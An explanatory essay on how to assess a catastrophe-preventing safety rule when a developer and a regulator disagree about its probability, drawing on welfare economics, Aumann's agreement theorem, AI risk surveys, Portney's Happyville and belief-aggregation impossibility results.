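# Judging safety rules when developers and regulators disagree about the risk of catastrophe

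## Why do a developer and a regulator value the same safety rule differently?

Governments impose safety rules on activities that carry a small chance of very large harm, such as nuclear power, aviation, work with dangerous pathogens and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence. The cost of such a rule is certain, but the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. To judge whether the rule is worth its cost, economists carry out a welfare assessment, in which they estimate, usually in money, how the rule changes the well-being of everyone it affects and weigh the gains against the losses. They can estimate the probability of a road accident from past records, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. The firm that must obey the rule may think the catastrophe is fifty times less likely than the regulator that wrote the rule does. How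 the assessor should handle this disagreement is a question for welfare economics and for decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

A party's belief is the probability it assigns to an outcome. A rule's expected value is the average of its values across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-fifty chance of losing $500 has an expected cost of $10. Someone who is risk neutral cares only about this figure and would pay at most $10 to be rid of the chance. Most people would pay somewhat more. Assuming that the developer and the regulator are both risk neutral rules out attitudes to risk as a source of conflict between them.

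### The testing rule

Suppose a rule requires a developer to test a new technology before releasing it. The tests cost the developer $10 billion and eliminate the risk of a catastrophe that would do $1,000 billion of damage. The developer would bear $100 billion of that damage, through lost assets and business, and the public would bear the other $900 billion. The developer thinks the probability of a catastrophe without the tests is 0.1%, while the regulator and the public think it is 5%. All three are risk neutral and disagree only about the probability.

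If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, the testing rule's total value in billions of dollars is 1,000*p* − 10. The rule is worth 100*p* − 10 to the developer and 900*p* to the public, which pays nothing for the tests.

| Probability of catastrophe | Net value to the developer | Net value to the public | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (developer's belief) | −$9.9bn | +$0.9bn | −$9bn |
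| 1% | −$9bn | +$9bn | $0 |
| 5% (regulator's and public's belief) | −$5bn | +$45bn | +$40bn |
| 10% | $0 | +$90bn | +$90bn |

Society loses $9 billion by adopting the rule if we use the developer's probability of catastrophe, and gains $40 billion if we use the regulator's. The expected benefit equals the cost at a probability of 1%, called the break-even probability. Official assessors sometimes compute this figure when they have no probability they trust. Two beliefs about the risk lead to different verdicts on the rule only if they lie on opposite sides of the break-even probability. If the developer had believed 2% and the regulator 17%, they would have disagreed widely about the risk but still agreed that the tests were good for society.

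An assessor can add up welfare in two ways. Ex ante welfare is the sum of each party's expected gain, calculated with that party's own belief about the risk. For the testing rule, this is the developer's −$9.9 billion plus the public's +$45 billion, or +$35.1 billion. Ex post welfare starts from society's total gain or loss in each outcome and weights these totals by a single probability. The rule leaves society $990 billion better off if the catastrophe would have struck and $10 billion worse off if not. Everyone in the example agrees on these totals but not on how likely each outcome is, so ex post welfare is −$9 billion with the developer's probability and +$40 billion with the regulator's. For risk-neutral parties who share the same belief, the ex ante and ex post methods give the same answer. Here the answers differ because the parties' beliefs differ.

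### External harm and belief disagreement

The developer has two reasons to oppose the testing rule. One is external harm, which is harm that falls on people other than the party whose decision causes it. Nine-tenths of the damage here is external. Even if the developer accepted the regulator's 5% estimate of the risk, it would expect the tests to save it only $5 billion, which is 5% of its $100 billion share of the damage. The tests would cost it $10 billion, so it would be $5 billion worse off and would still object to the rule. Its private break-even probability is 10%, ten times society's.

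The other reason is that the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a law made the developer pay the entire $1,000 billion, so that no harm was external, but it still put the risk at 0.1%. It would expect the tests to save $1 billion and would oppose them because they cost $9 billion more than that. A developer with the same belief that cared only about the public good would also object.

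Each cause increases the effect of the other. The developer's private valuation of the rule is −$9.9 billion and the regulator's valuation for society is +$40 billion, a gap of $49.9 billion. Changing only the developer's belief closes $4.9 billion of the gap, and making the developer count the public's losses at its own low probability closes $0.9 billion. The remaining $44.1 billion closes only if both change, because it consists of harm that the developer neither bears nor expects. A policy aimed at one cause alone may therefore look like a failure even when it works as intended.

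The public is also biased, because it pays nothing for the tests and so gains from them at any probability of catastrophe above zero, including the developer's estimate of 0.1%. Its support for the rule is therefore not evidence that the rule is worth $10 billion.

Both causes appear in economic work on AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include external harm and a difference of beliefs in one model, and assume that the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model racing developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer in such a race that does not bear the full risk has a reason to underinvest in safety, because doing more for safety leaves less computing power for winning. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from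 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to harm, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies. This roughly matches the division in the testing rule, although expert opinions about vulnerability don't establish the 90% figure.

### Good faith, private information and misstatement

A developer might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% while a regulator puts it at 5%. This disagreement can have quite different causes, and a remedy that works for one cause may be useless for another.

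The developer may know more than the regulator. For example, it may have run reassuring internal tests that the regulator has never seen. Economists call such knowledge private information. The remedy is to share it through disclosure duties, inspections or tests that both sides watch. The gap between their valuations should then narrow, though not necessarily towards the developer's figure, since a firm may also be withholding alarming results.

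Or the developer may not believe the probability it states. If the regulator decided on the testing rule by the developer's stated probability, a developer with any true belief below 10% would want to stop the rule, and could do so by claiming a figure below 1%. The public has the opposite incentive, to claim a figure above 1% whatever it really thinks. More discussion does little to prevent such strategic misstatement. It helps more to penalize false statements, check statements against internal records, or design the rule so that it doesn't depend on anyone's stated probability.

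A developer and a regulator disagree purely in their beliefs when both are honest and have shared what they know, but still assign different probabilities to catastrophe. More disclosure or punishment wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Someone must still decide whether to adopt the rule, and needs a criterion that doesn't assume either side is right.

The categories overlap in practice, because a belief held in good faith can also be private information. For example, the regulator may know that developers tend to be optimistic without knowing how optimistic this one is. Guerreiro and colleagues study that case. Jensen and colleagues examine the reverse, in which competing developers hold different beliefs about how much it costs to make a system safe, know one another's beliefs accurately, and still act on their own beliefs.

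Outsiders often find it hard to tell which kind of disagreement they are looking at. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, alleged that executives soften their language for the press, while "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). If he is right, some public optimism misstates what executives believe, but this is one former employee's accusation, and it names nobody. Warnings are also open to suspicion, because talk of world-ending power may advertise a product. When an interviewer raised the subject of marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind offered the fact that the laboratory pays her as a reason to distrust her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých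 AI laboratoří*. The disagreement among senior scientists looks more sincere. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like him hold the Turing Award, dismiss such fears as overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this split as a reason for modelling disagreement.

### Why rational people can keep disagreeing

Under certain conditions, two reasonable people who know each other's views must agree. A person's prior is the probability they hold before seeing any evidence, and their posterior is the probability they hold after seeing it. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that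 the other knows this, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of circumstances that both parties commonly know to contain the true one. The developer would have arrived at 0.1% whatever evidence it received within that set, because otherwise its figure would not be common knowledge. Its probability of catastrophe given the set must therefore be 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the regulator's is 5%. But if the two share a prior, they must assign the same probability to catastrophe given that set, so their figures cannot differ.

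Each side's stated belief is evidence of what that side has seen. A regulator who shares the developer's prior and hears the developer put the risk at 0.1% should infer that the developer has seen something reassuring, and should lower its own estimate. If the regulator still says 4%, the developer should wonder what the regulator has seen. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange ends in agreement after a finite number of rounds if each side has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence.

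The argument depends mostly on the assumption of a common prior. Its defenders hold that rational people differ only because they have seen different things, so an apparent difference in priors is really an overlooked difference in information. Critics reply that rationality requires people's probabilities to be consistent and to respond properly to evidence, but doesn't determine which probabilities they should start with. This hardly matters for a risk that recurs often, because the data soon outweigh the prior, but estimates of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe may depend mostly on the prior.

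Shared evidence may not settle the disagreement either. The developer puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 999, and the regulator puts them at 1 to 19. Suppose a test gives a result that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Each side then multiplies its odds by ten, following Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. The developer moves to 10 to 999, or 0.99%, and the regulator to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Neither has made a mistake, and the developer is still just below the break-even probability. Many such results would bring their estimates close together, but a catastrophe that can happen only once may not allow that many.

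The theorem also assumes that the two sides trust each other's reports. If the regulator suspects the developer of misstating its estimate, it learns very little from hearing "0.1%", and the two may still disagree even with a common prior.

### How far apart the measured beliefs are

Surveys about AI give some idea of how wide such disagreement can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey that tracks the forecasts of leading AI experts, the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses slowly and remains merely a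 capable assistant, the median expert put this probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%.

The two beliefs in the testing rule fall within this range. A developer who expects slow progress and looks only to 2030 could cite the median expert for a risk close to 0.1%, while a regulator who expects rapid progress and looks to 2050 could cite the same expert for 5%.

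A median forecast doesn't show how much individual experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts, across all the panel's questions up to late 2025, to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. For example, when asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

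Estimates of extinction risk vary even more widely. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles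 of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25.

In the 2023 round, the median was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the group assigned versions of its question at random and that every version in that round gave a median of 5% or 10%. The answers therefore do not seem to depend on one choice of words. On other subjects, wording matters a great deal. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

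Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard University, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are probably not typical, and the adapted question also specified "unimpeded" development. The researchers' answers may be skewed in the same way, though less so, because only 10% of those asked responded.

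The public does not clearly belong to either side. The LEAP panel also estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Yet SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, so an assessor could not use such an answer in the testing rule.

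Even the numerical surveys do not quite supply the probability needed to assess the rule, which is that of a $1,000 billion loss. Such a loss is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered a lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of reaching it between 2025 and 2030. They assumed business as usual, which is useful because the assessment needs the probability without the rule. As a reader's comment under Hanania's essay observes, some forecasters may give low figures because they expect governments to step in, in which case those figures would not be an argument against regulating.

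Some people who build AI also think the risk is high. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former laboratory staff, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania notes that members of safety teams are over-represented among them. Still, people at the same company may hold estimates on both sides of the break-even probability, and its safety researchers may not share the 0.1% estimate on which it opposes a rule.

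## Whose beliefs should the assessment use?

To get a single figure for the testing rule, an assessor has to use one probability of catastrophe. It could come from the regulator, independent experts, the people the catastrophe would hurt, or the developer. The regulator's 5% gives a gain of $40 billion, and the developer's 0.1% gives a loss of $9 billion. The public agrees with the regulator in this example, but in other disputes it is the most or least frightened party. The assessor could also average the parties' beliefs, but averaging has its own difficulties. It makes sense to ask first whether any one party has a good enough claim to supply the probability alone.

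### The regulator's belief

Economists who study mistaken beliefs often assume that the planner, an imagined official who chooses policy for society, holds a single, true belief. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong list 2007 work by Glen Weyl as one example in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2012). Sandroni and Squintani make the same assumption in *Overconfidence, Insurance, and Paternalism* (2007), which studies an insurance market where some customers underestimate their own risk. In the standard model, compulsory insurance can make every customer better off when insurers cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. Sandroni and Squintani found that it makes the safe ones worse off if enough customers are overconfident.

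There is a good case for this approach when the planner actually knows the probability. A driver's risk of an accident depends on how he drives, even if he thinks accidents only happen to other people. A planner who wants people's lives to go well on average should therefore use the actual frequency. Using one probability for everyone also makes the assessment consistent. In the case of the testing rule, the catastrophe either happens to both the developer and the public or to neither, so it is odd to add up their gains as if its probability were 0.1% for one and 5% for the other.

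But unlike insurers, who have records of millions of accidents, the regulator has no records of the catastrophe. If it assesses the rule using its own estimate of 5%, it assumes that it is right about what the developer disputes. By the same reasoning, the developer could use 0.1% and conclude that the rule is wasteful. Brunnermeier and colleagues raise this objection when they ask whose belief is wrong and which belief a planner should use, and they warn that a planner "cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs". The result would also depend on who runs the regulator. If a new head believed the risk was 0.5%, the $40 billion gain would become a $5 billion loss, even with no new evidence.

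A regulator can also be inconsistent about when it trusts other people's beliefs. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, W. Kip Viscusi complained that policymakers sometimes assume the public is irrational when this helps justify intervention, but overlook people's cognitive limits when a policy needs the public to understand a risk and respond to it.

However, the developer has to dispute the regulator's 5% estimate, and cannot fairly object that the regulator is being paternalistic. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz define paternalistic regulators as those who try to reduce the risks that people impose on themselves, but nine-tenths of the damage that the testing rule aims to prevent would fall on people other than the developer. By the regulator's estimate, the tests save the public $45 billion in expectation, which covers the cost of the tests even if the assessor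 ignores the developer's own share of the damage.

### The beliefs of independent experts

Outside experts neither wrote the rule nor have to pay for it, but relying on them may not solve the problem of the regulator judging its own case, because someone must still choose the experts and the question they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives risk estimates close to 0.1% in some scenarios and close to 5% in others, depending on the date and the speed of progress, so an official who chooses the scenario largely determines the result.

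Experts also make ordinary errors of judgement. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of how government agencies handle experiments that might go disastrously wrong, starts from the view that experts, citizens and politicians all share the same cognitive biases. Experts do have more knowledge to draw on, and the case for using their beliefs is strongest where they have run relevant tests and agree on the results. Paul Portney's best-known example describes such a situation.

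### The people exposed, and the trouble in Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asks the reader to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance, including several from an activist group that campaigns against environmental causes of cancer. None of them finds any sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They can't prove it harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on its being so. The director has explained this to the residents repeatedly and skilfully, but they distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

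Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero, or something in between. He does not answer the question, and invites readers to send him their answers.

Economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1,000,000. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes a democratic defence of that answer by Dudley and Mannix, who argue that governments do not change election results on the grounds that voters are biased, and so should not replace what consumers want with what a regulator thinks they ought to want. A more theoretical defence comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 account of rational choice, which infers both the probabilities people assign and their tastes from what they choose. If beliefs are part of preferences, as Brunnermeier and colleagues summarise Savage's view, then overruling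 the residents' fear of the water is like overruling their taste in food.

The argument for counting the treatment plant's benefit as zero is that the plant would prevent no cancers. The residents want it as a means to better health, so their preference is mistaken in a way that a taste for spicy food can't be. The town could instead spend the $1,000,000 on something that would make people healthier.

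Portney then changes the story so that an industrial polluter put the substance in the water, the $1,000 figure comes from a high-quality survey, and somebody has sued. Would a reader who answered $1,000,000 to the original question also make the polluter pay $1,000,000 a year in damages, even though the world's best assessors find no evidence of harm? That answer is harder to give, because the residents are no longer spending their own money to relieve their fears.

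The testing rule resembles the lawsuit more than the original story, since the developer pays and the public does not. Respect for people's beliefs about their own affairs is no reason to apply the public's 5% to the developer's money. Applied evenly, that principle lets each party value its own gains and losses by its own belief, which gives an ex ante total of $35.1 billion. The rule passes on that total only because the public's belief is used for the nine-tenths of the damage that the public would suffer. If the public were as wrong as the residents of Happyville, $45 billion of the benefit would be imaginary.

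Lay people may also underestimate risks. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* warns that people with no experience of a rare disaster may decide that it deserves no attention. An assessor who deferred to them would then approve too few rules. On AI, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared registered US voters with experts on 18 scenarios. Both groups thought that existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging if they happened. The groups differed more in how they connected the risks. Voters tended to link misuse of AI to political and economic trouble, and those in turn to catastrophe, while experts treated the likelihoods as more independent. So voters seem to rank the risks sensibly, but the decision on the testing rule depends on whether the probability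 of catastrophe is above or below 1%, which a ranking cannot show.

### When false fears do real damage

François Salanié and Nicolas Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, turned Portney's story into a formal model. The citizens wrongly believe that their water is contaminated, and a benevolent director decides whether to invest in cleaning it. A populist director maximises social welfare as calculated with the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, and a paternalistic director maximises it using his own. Salanié and Treich found that either director may invest. The paternalist may do so even though he knows the water is safe, because he must take into account how citizens with these beliefs respond to regulation.

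Suppose the first litre of tap water each year is worth $2 to a resident, and each further litre is worth slightly less, until the thousandth is worth nothing. A resident who trusts the water drinks all 1,000 litres and gets $1,000 of value from them. A frightened resident who thinks each litre does $1 of expected damage to their health stops at 500. By that resident's own beliefs, the supply is worth only $250, so they would pay up to $750 a year to have it cleaned. The paternalist knows the water is harmless, but he also sees that the resident is giving up 500 litres worth $250 to them, and he expects them to start drinking it again once the treatment plant opens. In a town of 1,000 frightened residents, the populist would spend up to $750,000 a year on the plant and the paternalist up to $250,000. If the residents had correct beliefs, neither would spend anything.

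The same arithmetic covers less extreme mistakes. Let *b* be the resident's probability that the substance is harmful, *p* the director's, *h* the damage per litre if it is, and *k* the amount by which the value of each further litre falls ($0.002 in the example). By the director's belief, the resident's wrong choice of how much to drink costs them

(*b* − *p*)² *h*² / 2*k*.

The difference between the beliefs is squared, so it doesn't matter whether residents are too frightened or too relaxed. Residents who are too relaxed drink water that does them more harm than good, and those who are too frightened go without water that would benefit them on balance. Cleaning the water reduces *h*, which makes either mistake less harmful. A paternalist in this example therefore always regulates more than he would if the residents shared his belief.

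That conclusion depends on the details of the example. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, found that in many situations the regulator's adjustment does depend on how far apart the beliefs are, not on who is more pessimistic. But it also identified the condition under which a wider gap always makes the regulator do less. In Happyville, the paternalist has a reason to build the plant only if fear changes what people drink, the plant would restore their trust, and he has no cheaper way to reassure them. Portney rules out cheaper reassurance by making the residents distrust officials. In a more trusting town, publishing the ten assessors' findings might reassure residents at a much lower cost.

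Fear is also unpleasant in itself. Robert Pollak (1998), in *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, considered how an assessment should treat imagined risks. Olof Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, proposed that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences as such, and accepted that this is sometimes paternalistic. Perceived risks still count in his approach, because worrying makes people suffer and because people make market choices based on their beliefs. He derived rules for how much a government should spend on reducing a risk and how much on correcting people's beliefs about it. In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (2008), he extended the analysis to taxes that correct for people's mistakes about harm to themselves, such as a tax on fatty food.

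So even an assessor who accepted the developer's 0.1% should consider more than the $9 billion loss. If the tests also reassured people who would otherwise lose sleep or avoid a useful product, that relief would count as a benefit. It would have to be worth $9 billion, or $90 each for 100 million people, to justify the rule. The assessor would need evidence that the public's fear costs that much and that testing relieves it. Reassurance can also do harm. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point out that people drive differently on roads they consider difficult, so users who trust a tested product may become careless with it.

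Counting fear as a harm also gives people a reason to create it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe how a belief about risk spreads, partly because people learn from what others seem to think and partly because they adjust what they say in public to stay socially acceptable. Activists can set off such a cascade to advance their agendas, with sometimes good and sometimes bad results. Of a thousand frightened residents, only a few may have formed their opinions independently. The assessor still has to count everyone's distress, but shouldn't treat their beliefs as a thousand separate pieces of evidence about the water.

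### The developer's claim to know best

The developer can argue that it designed the technology, has watched it fail in the laboratory, and understands it far better than a regulator who has only read the documentation. The general point behind this argument is reasonable. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives the example of a woman who judges her risk of breast cancer partly by facts about herself that the guidelines for preventive treatment don't use. A planner who disregards her judgement loses any information those facts provide.

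A developer that has such facts can usually show them to the regulator, and after that they are no longer a reason to prefer the developer's belief. The developer may still have judgement built up through experience, which may be valuable but is hard for an outsider to check. That judgement also covers only part of the question. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the technology develops a dangerous fault and society then fails to contain it. The developer might reach its 0.1% by putting the chance of a fault at 2% and the chance that society fails to contain it at 5%. The regulator might reach its 5% from 10% and 50%. The developer's engineers are probably the better judges of faults, but they have no special knowledge of hospitals, power grids or emergency services. An assessor who took the developer's 2% and the regulator's 50% would get 1%, which is exactly the break-even probability,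 so deferring to the developer on faults would not be enough to support its verdict on the rule.

Some developers acknowledge limits to what they know. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the long-term risks of extremely capable systems are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model". He also said that the only appropriate way to address the risks is to release products and learn from them. A regulator might agree that the risks are hard to model and, for that reason, doubt that releasing products is the only appropriate way to address them.

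The usual reply to the developer is that its beliefs are likely to be too optimistic, even if it is sincere. It benefits from believing that its product is safe, and people are good at finding reasons to believe what they want to be true. Selection would have a similar effect even without wishful thinking. Suppose three firms study the same technology and honestly estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Each would earn $0.5 billion by releasing it untested and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, so a firm goes ahead only if it puts the risk below 0.5%. Only the firm that estimates 0.1% goes ahead, so it is the only one the regulator meets. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth.

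These are reasons to expect developers to be optimistic, but they don't show how optimistic developers are. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this optimism in their model, and also assume that the developer expects new evidence, on average, to lower society's estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged. They judge what is socially best by society's beliefs, and their results on regulation follow from that choice. They justify assuming optimism by citing concerns that developers may underestimate harm, which is reasonable for a model but wouldn't show that a particular developer is wrong.

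Self-interest and selection can bias the other parties too. People who worry about a technology may be more likely to take jobs regulating it, and a regulator can expect more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed. Politicians may lean the other way. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes Richard Posner, who argued that officials with short terms steeply discount unlikely disasters because these will probably not happen soon enough to harm their careers. If an assessor excluded everyone with a motive to be wrong, there would be few people left to consult.

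A stronger objection to using the developer's belief is that the rule would exempt the firms least worried about the risk. This objection holds even if developers are no more biased than anyone else. If each developer's own belief decided whether it must test, a cautious firm that put the risk at 2% would have to spend $10 billion on tests, while a firm that put the same risk at 0.1% would be exempt.

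### What a track record could settle

The natural way to choose between forecasters is to compare how accurate their past predictions were. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. For the testing rule, the ideal record would cover many similar technologies released without tests and include what the developer and the regulator had predicted for each.

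Very little of that record could ever exist. The developer gives a 99.9% probability that an untested release will pass without a catastrophe, and the regulator gives 95%, so one uneventful release favours the developer's belief by a factor of only 1.05. Favouring it by a factor of 20 would take 60 uneventful releases in a row, all independent and equally risky. Even that would not settle whether the rule is worthwhile, because the rule breaks even at a 1% probability of catastrophe, and separating 0.1% from 1% with the same confidence would take more than 330 uneventful releases. One catastrophe would favour the regulator's belief by a factor of 50, but it would cost $1,000 billion. Technologies also change between releases, so the sixtieth may be much more dangerous than the first.

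The testing rule would remove some of the evidence about which side was right. Once the tests are compulsory and eliminate the risk, no catastrophe occurs, and both sides can say they expected this. If the catastrophe in dispute were human extinction, nobody would survive to learn that the optimists were wrong.

Track records on related questions are easier to get. Superforecasters earn their reputation by being right about events that resolve within months or a few years. An assessor could also ask the developer and the regulator to predict how often a system will fail in laboratory trials, how serious the failures will be, and how quickly staff will notice them. The assessor could then compare the predictions with the results. A developer would deserve to be believed about the 2% chance of a fault if it had repeatedly forecast its own failures accurately, but not if the results had kept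 surprising it.

Insurers offer another check, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk and customers when they overestimate it. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. This suggests that insurers don't trust anyone's estimate of the risk enough to set a price, though they may instead be avoiding losses too large or too closely connected to cover. In either case, a refusal to insure gives an assessor no probability to use.

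Success in predicting frequent, small events is also only indirect evidence of skill in predicting a rare, large one. Someone who predicts minor laboratory failures well may not know how often a minor failure turns into a catastrophe. An assessor needs a theory of how catastrophes happen to connect the two, and the developer and the regulator may disagree about that theory as much as about the final probability.

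## Can the assessor average the parties' beliefs?

If no single party has a good enough claim to supply the probability, the assessor could compromise by averaging the parties' figures. The midpoint between 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, and at that probability the testing rule is worth $15.5 billion to society. But averaging conflicts with the Pareto principle, one of the least disputed ideas in welfare economics. Under this principle, if every party prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. An assessor who averages must give up part of the principle and choose which kind of average to take.

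### Adding up welfare when everyone agrees on the risk

The formal case for adding up people's gains and losses comes largely from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem covers options whose probabilities everyone accepts, as with a fair lottery. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks these options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are for that person. He also assumed that society ranks them by an expected utility of its own and is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

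Society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, so its expected utility can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two options. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between what the two options would give them, and society's must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves like this for every pair of options and every bias of the coin. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, none of the weights needs to be negative.

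The developer and the public are risk neutral, so we can measure their utilities in money. If a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, the weighted sum for the testing rule is the total we have used so far, 1,000*p* − 10. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal weights, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists many disputes about the theorem's ethical meaning and about fairness in distribution. Harsanyi also took *p* as given, which is the more immediate difficulty for the testing rule.

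### How the Pareto principle produces a dictator

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups whose members disagree about both probabilities and values. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions always satisfy the Pareto principle. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only if it always takes its probabilities from the same member.

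Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found a similar result within Savage's framework for rational choice. Suppose society's preferences must fit this framework, and society must prefer whatever everyone strictly prefers. Then, under some technical restrictions, society has to copy one individual's preferences. If society must also side with anyone who has a strict preference when the others are indifferent, no social preferences can meet all the requirements.

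Two people and two states of the world are enough to see why. Suppose society puts the probability of catastrophe at *p*, gives the developer's welfare a weight of *v* and gives the public's a weight of *w*. Somebody offers the developer a side bet that pays it $999 in a catastrophe and costs it $1 otherwise. By the developer's own belief, the bet is worth 0.001 × 999 − 0.999 × 1, which is zero. The developer is therefore indifferent, and so is the public, which has nothing at stake. The Pareto principle (in the form that Harsanyi used) then requires society to be indifferent as well. But society values the bet at

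*v*(999*p* − (1 − *p*)) = *v*(1,000*p* − 1),

which is zero only if *p* is 0.1% or *v* is zero. A second bet pays the public $19 in a catastrophe and costs it $1 otherwise. The public is indifferent at its belief of 5%, and the same steps give *w*(20*p* − 1) = 0, so either *p* is 5% or *w* is zero. Since *p* can't be both 0.1% and 5%, one party's weight must be zero. If it is the public's, society uses the developer's probability and counts only the developer's welfare. The stronger form of the principle forbids a weight of zero, because society would then ignore a party that stood to gain while the other was indifferent.

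The conflict in this sketch arises only because the parties differ in interests as well as beliefs, so that some outcomes matter to just one of them. If the developer cared only about the public good, the two would have the same values, and any average of their beliefs would satisfy the Pareto principle.

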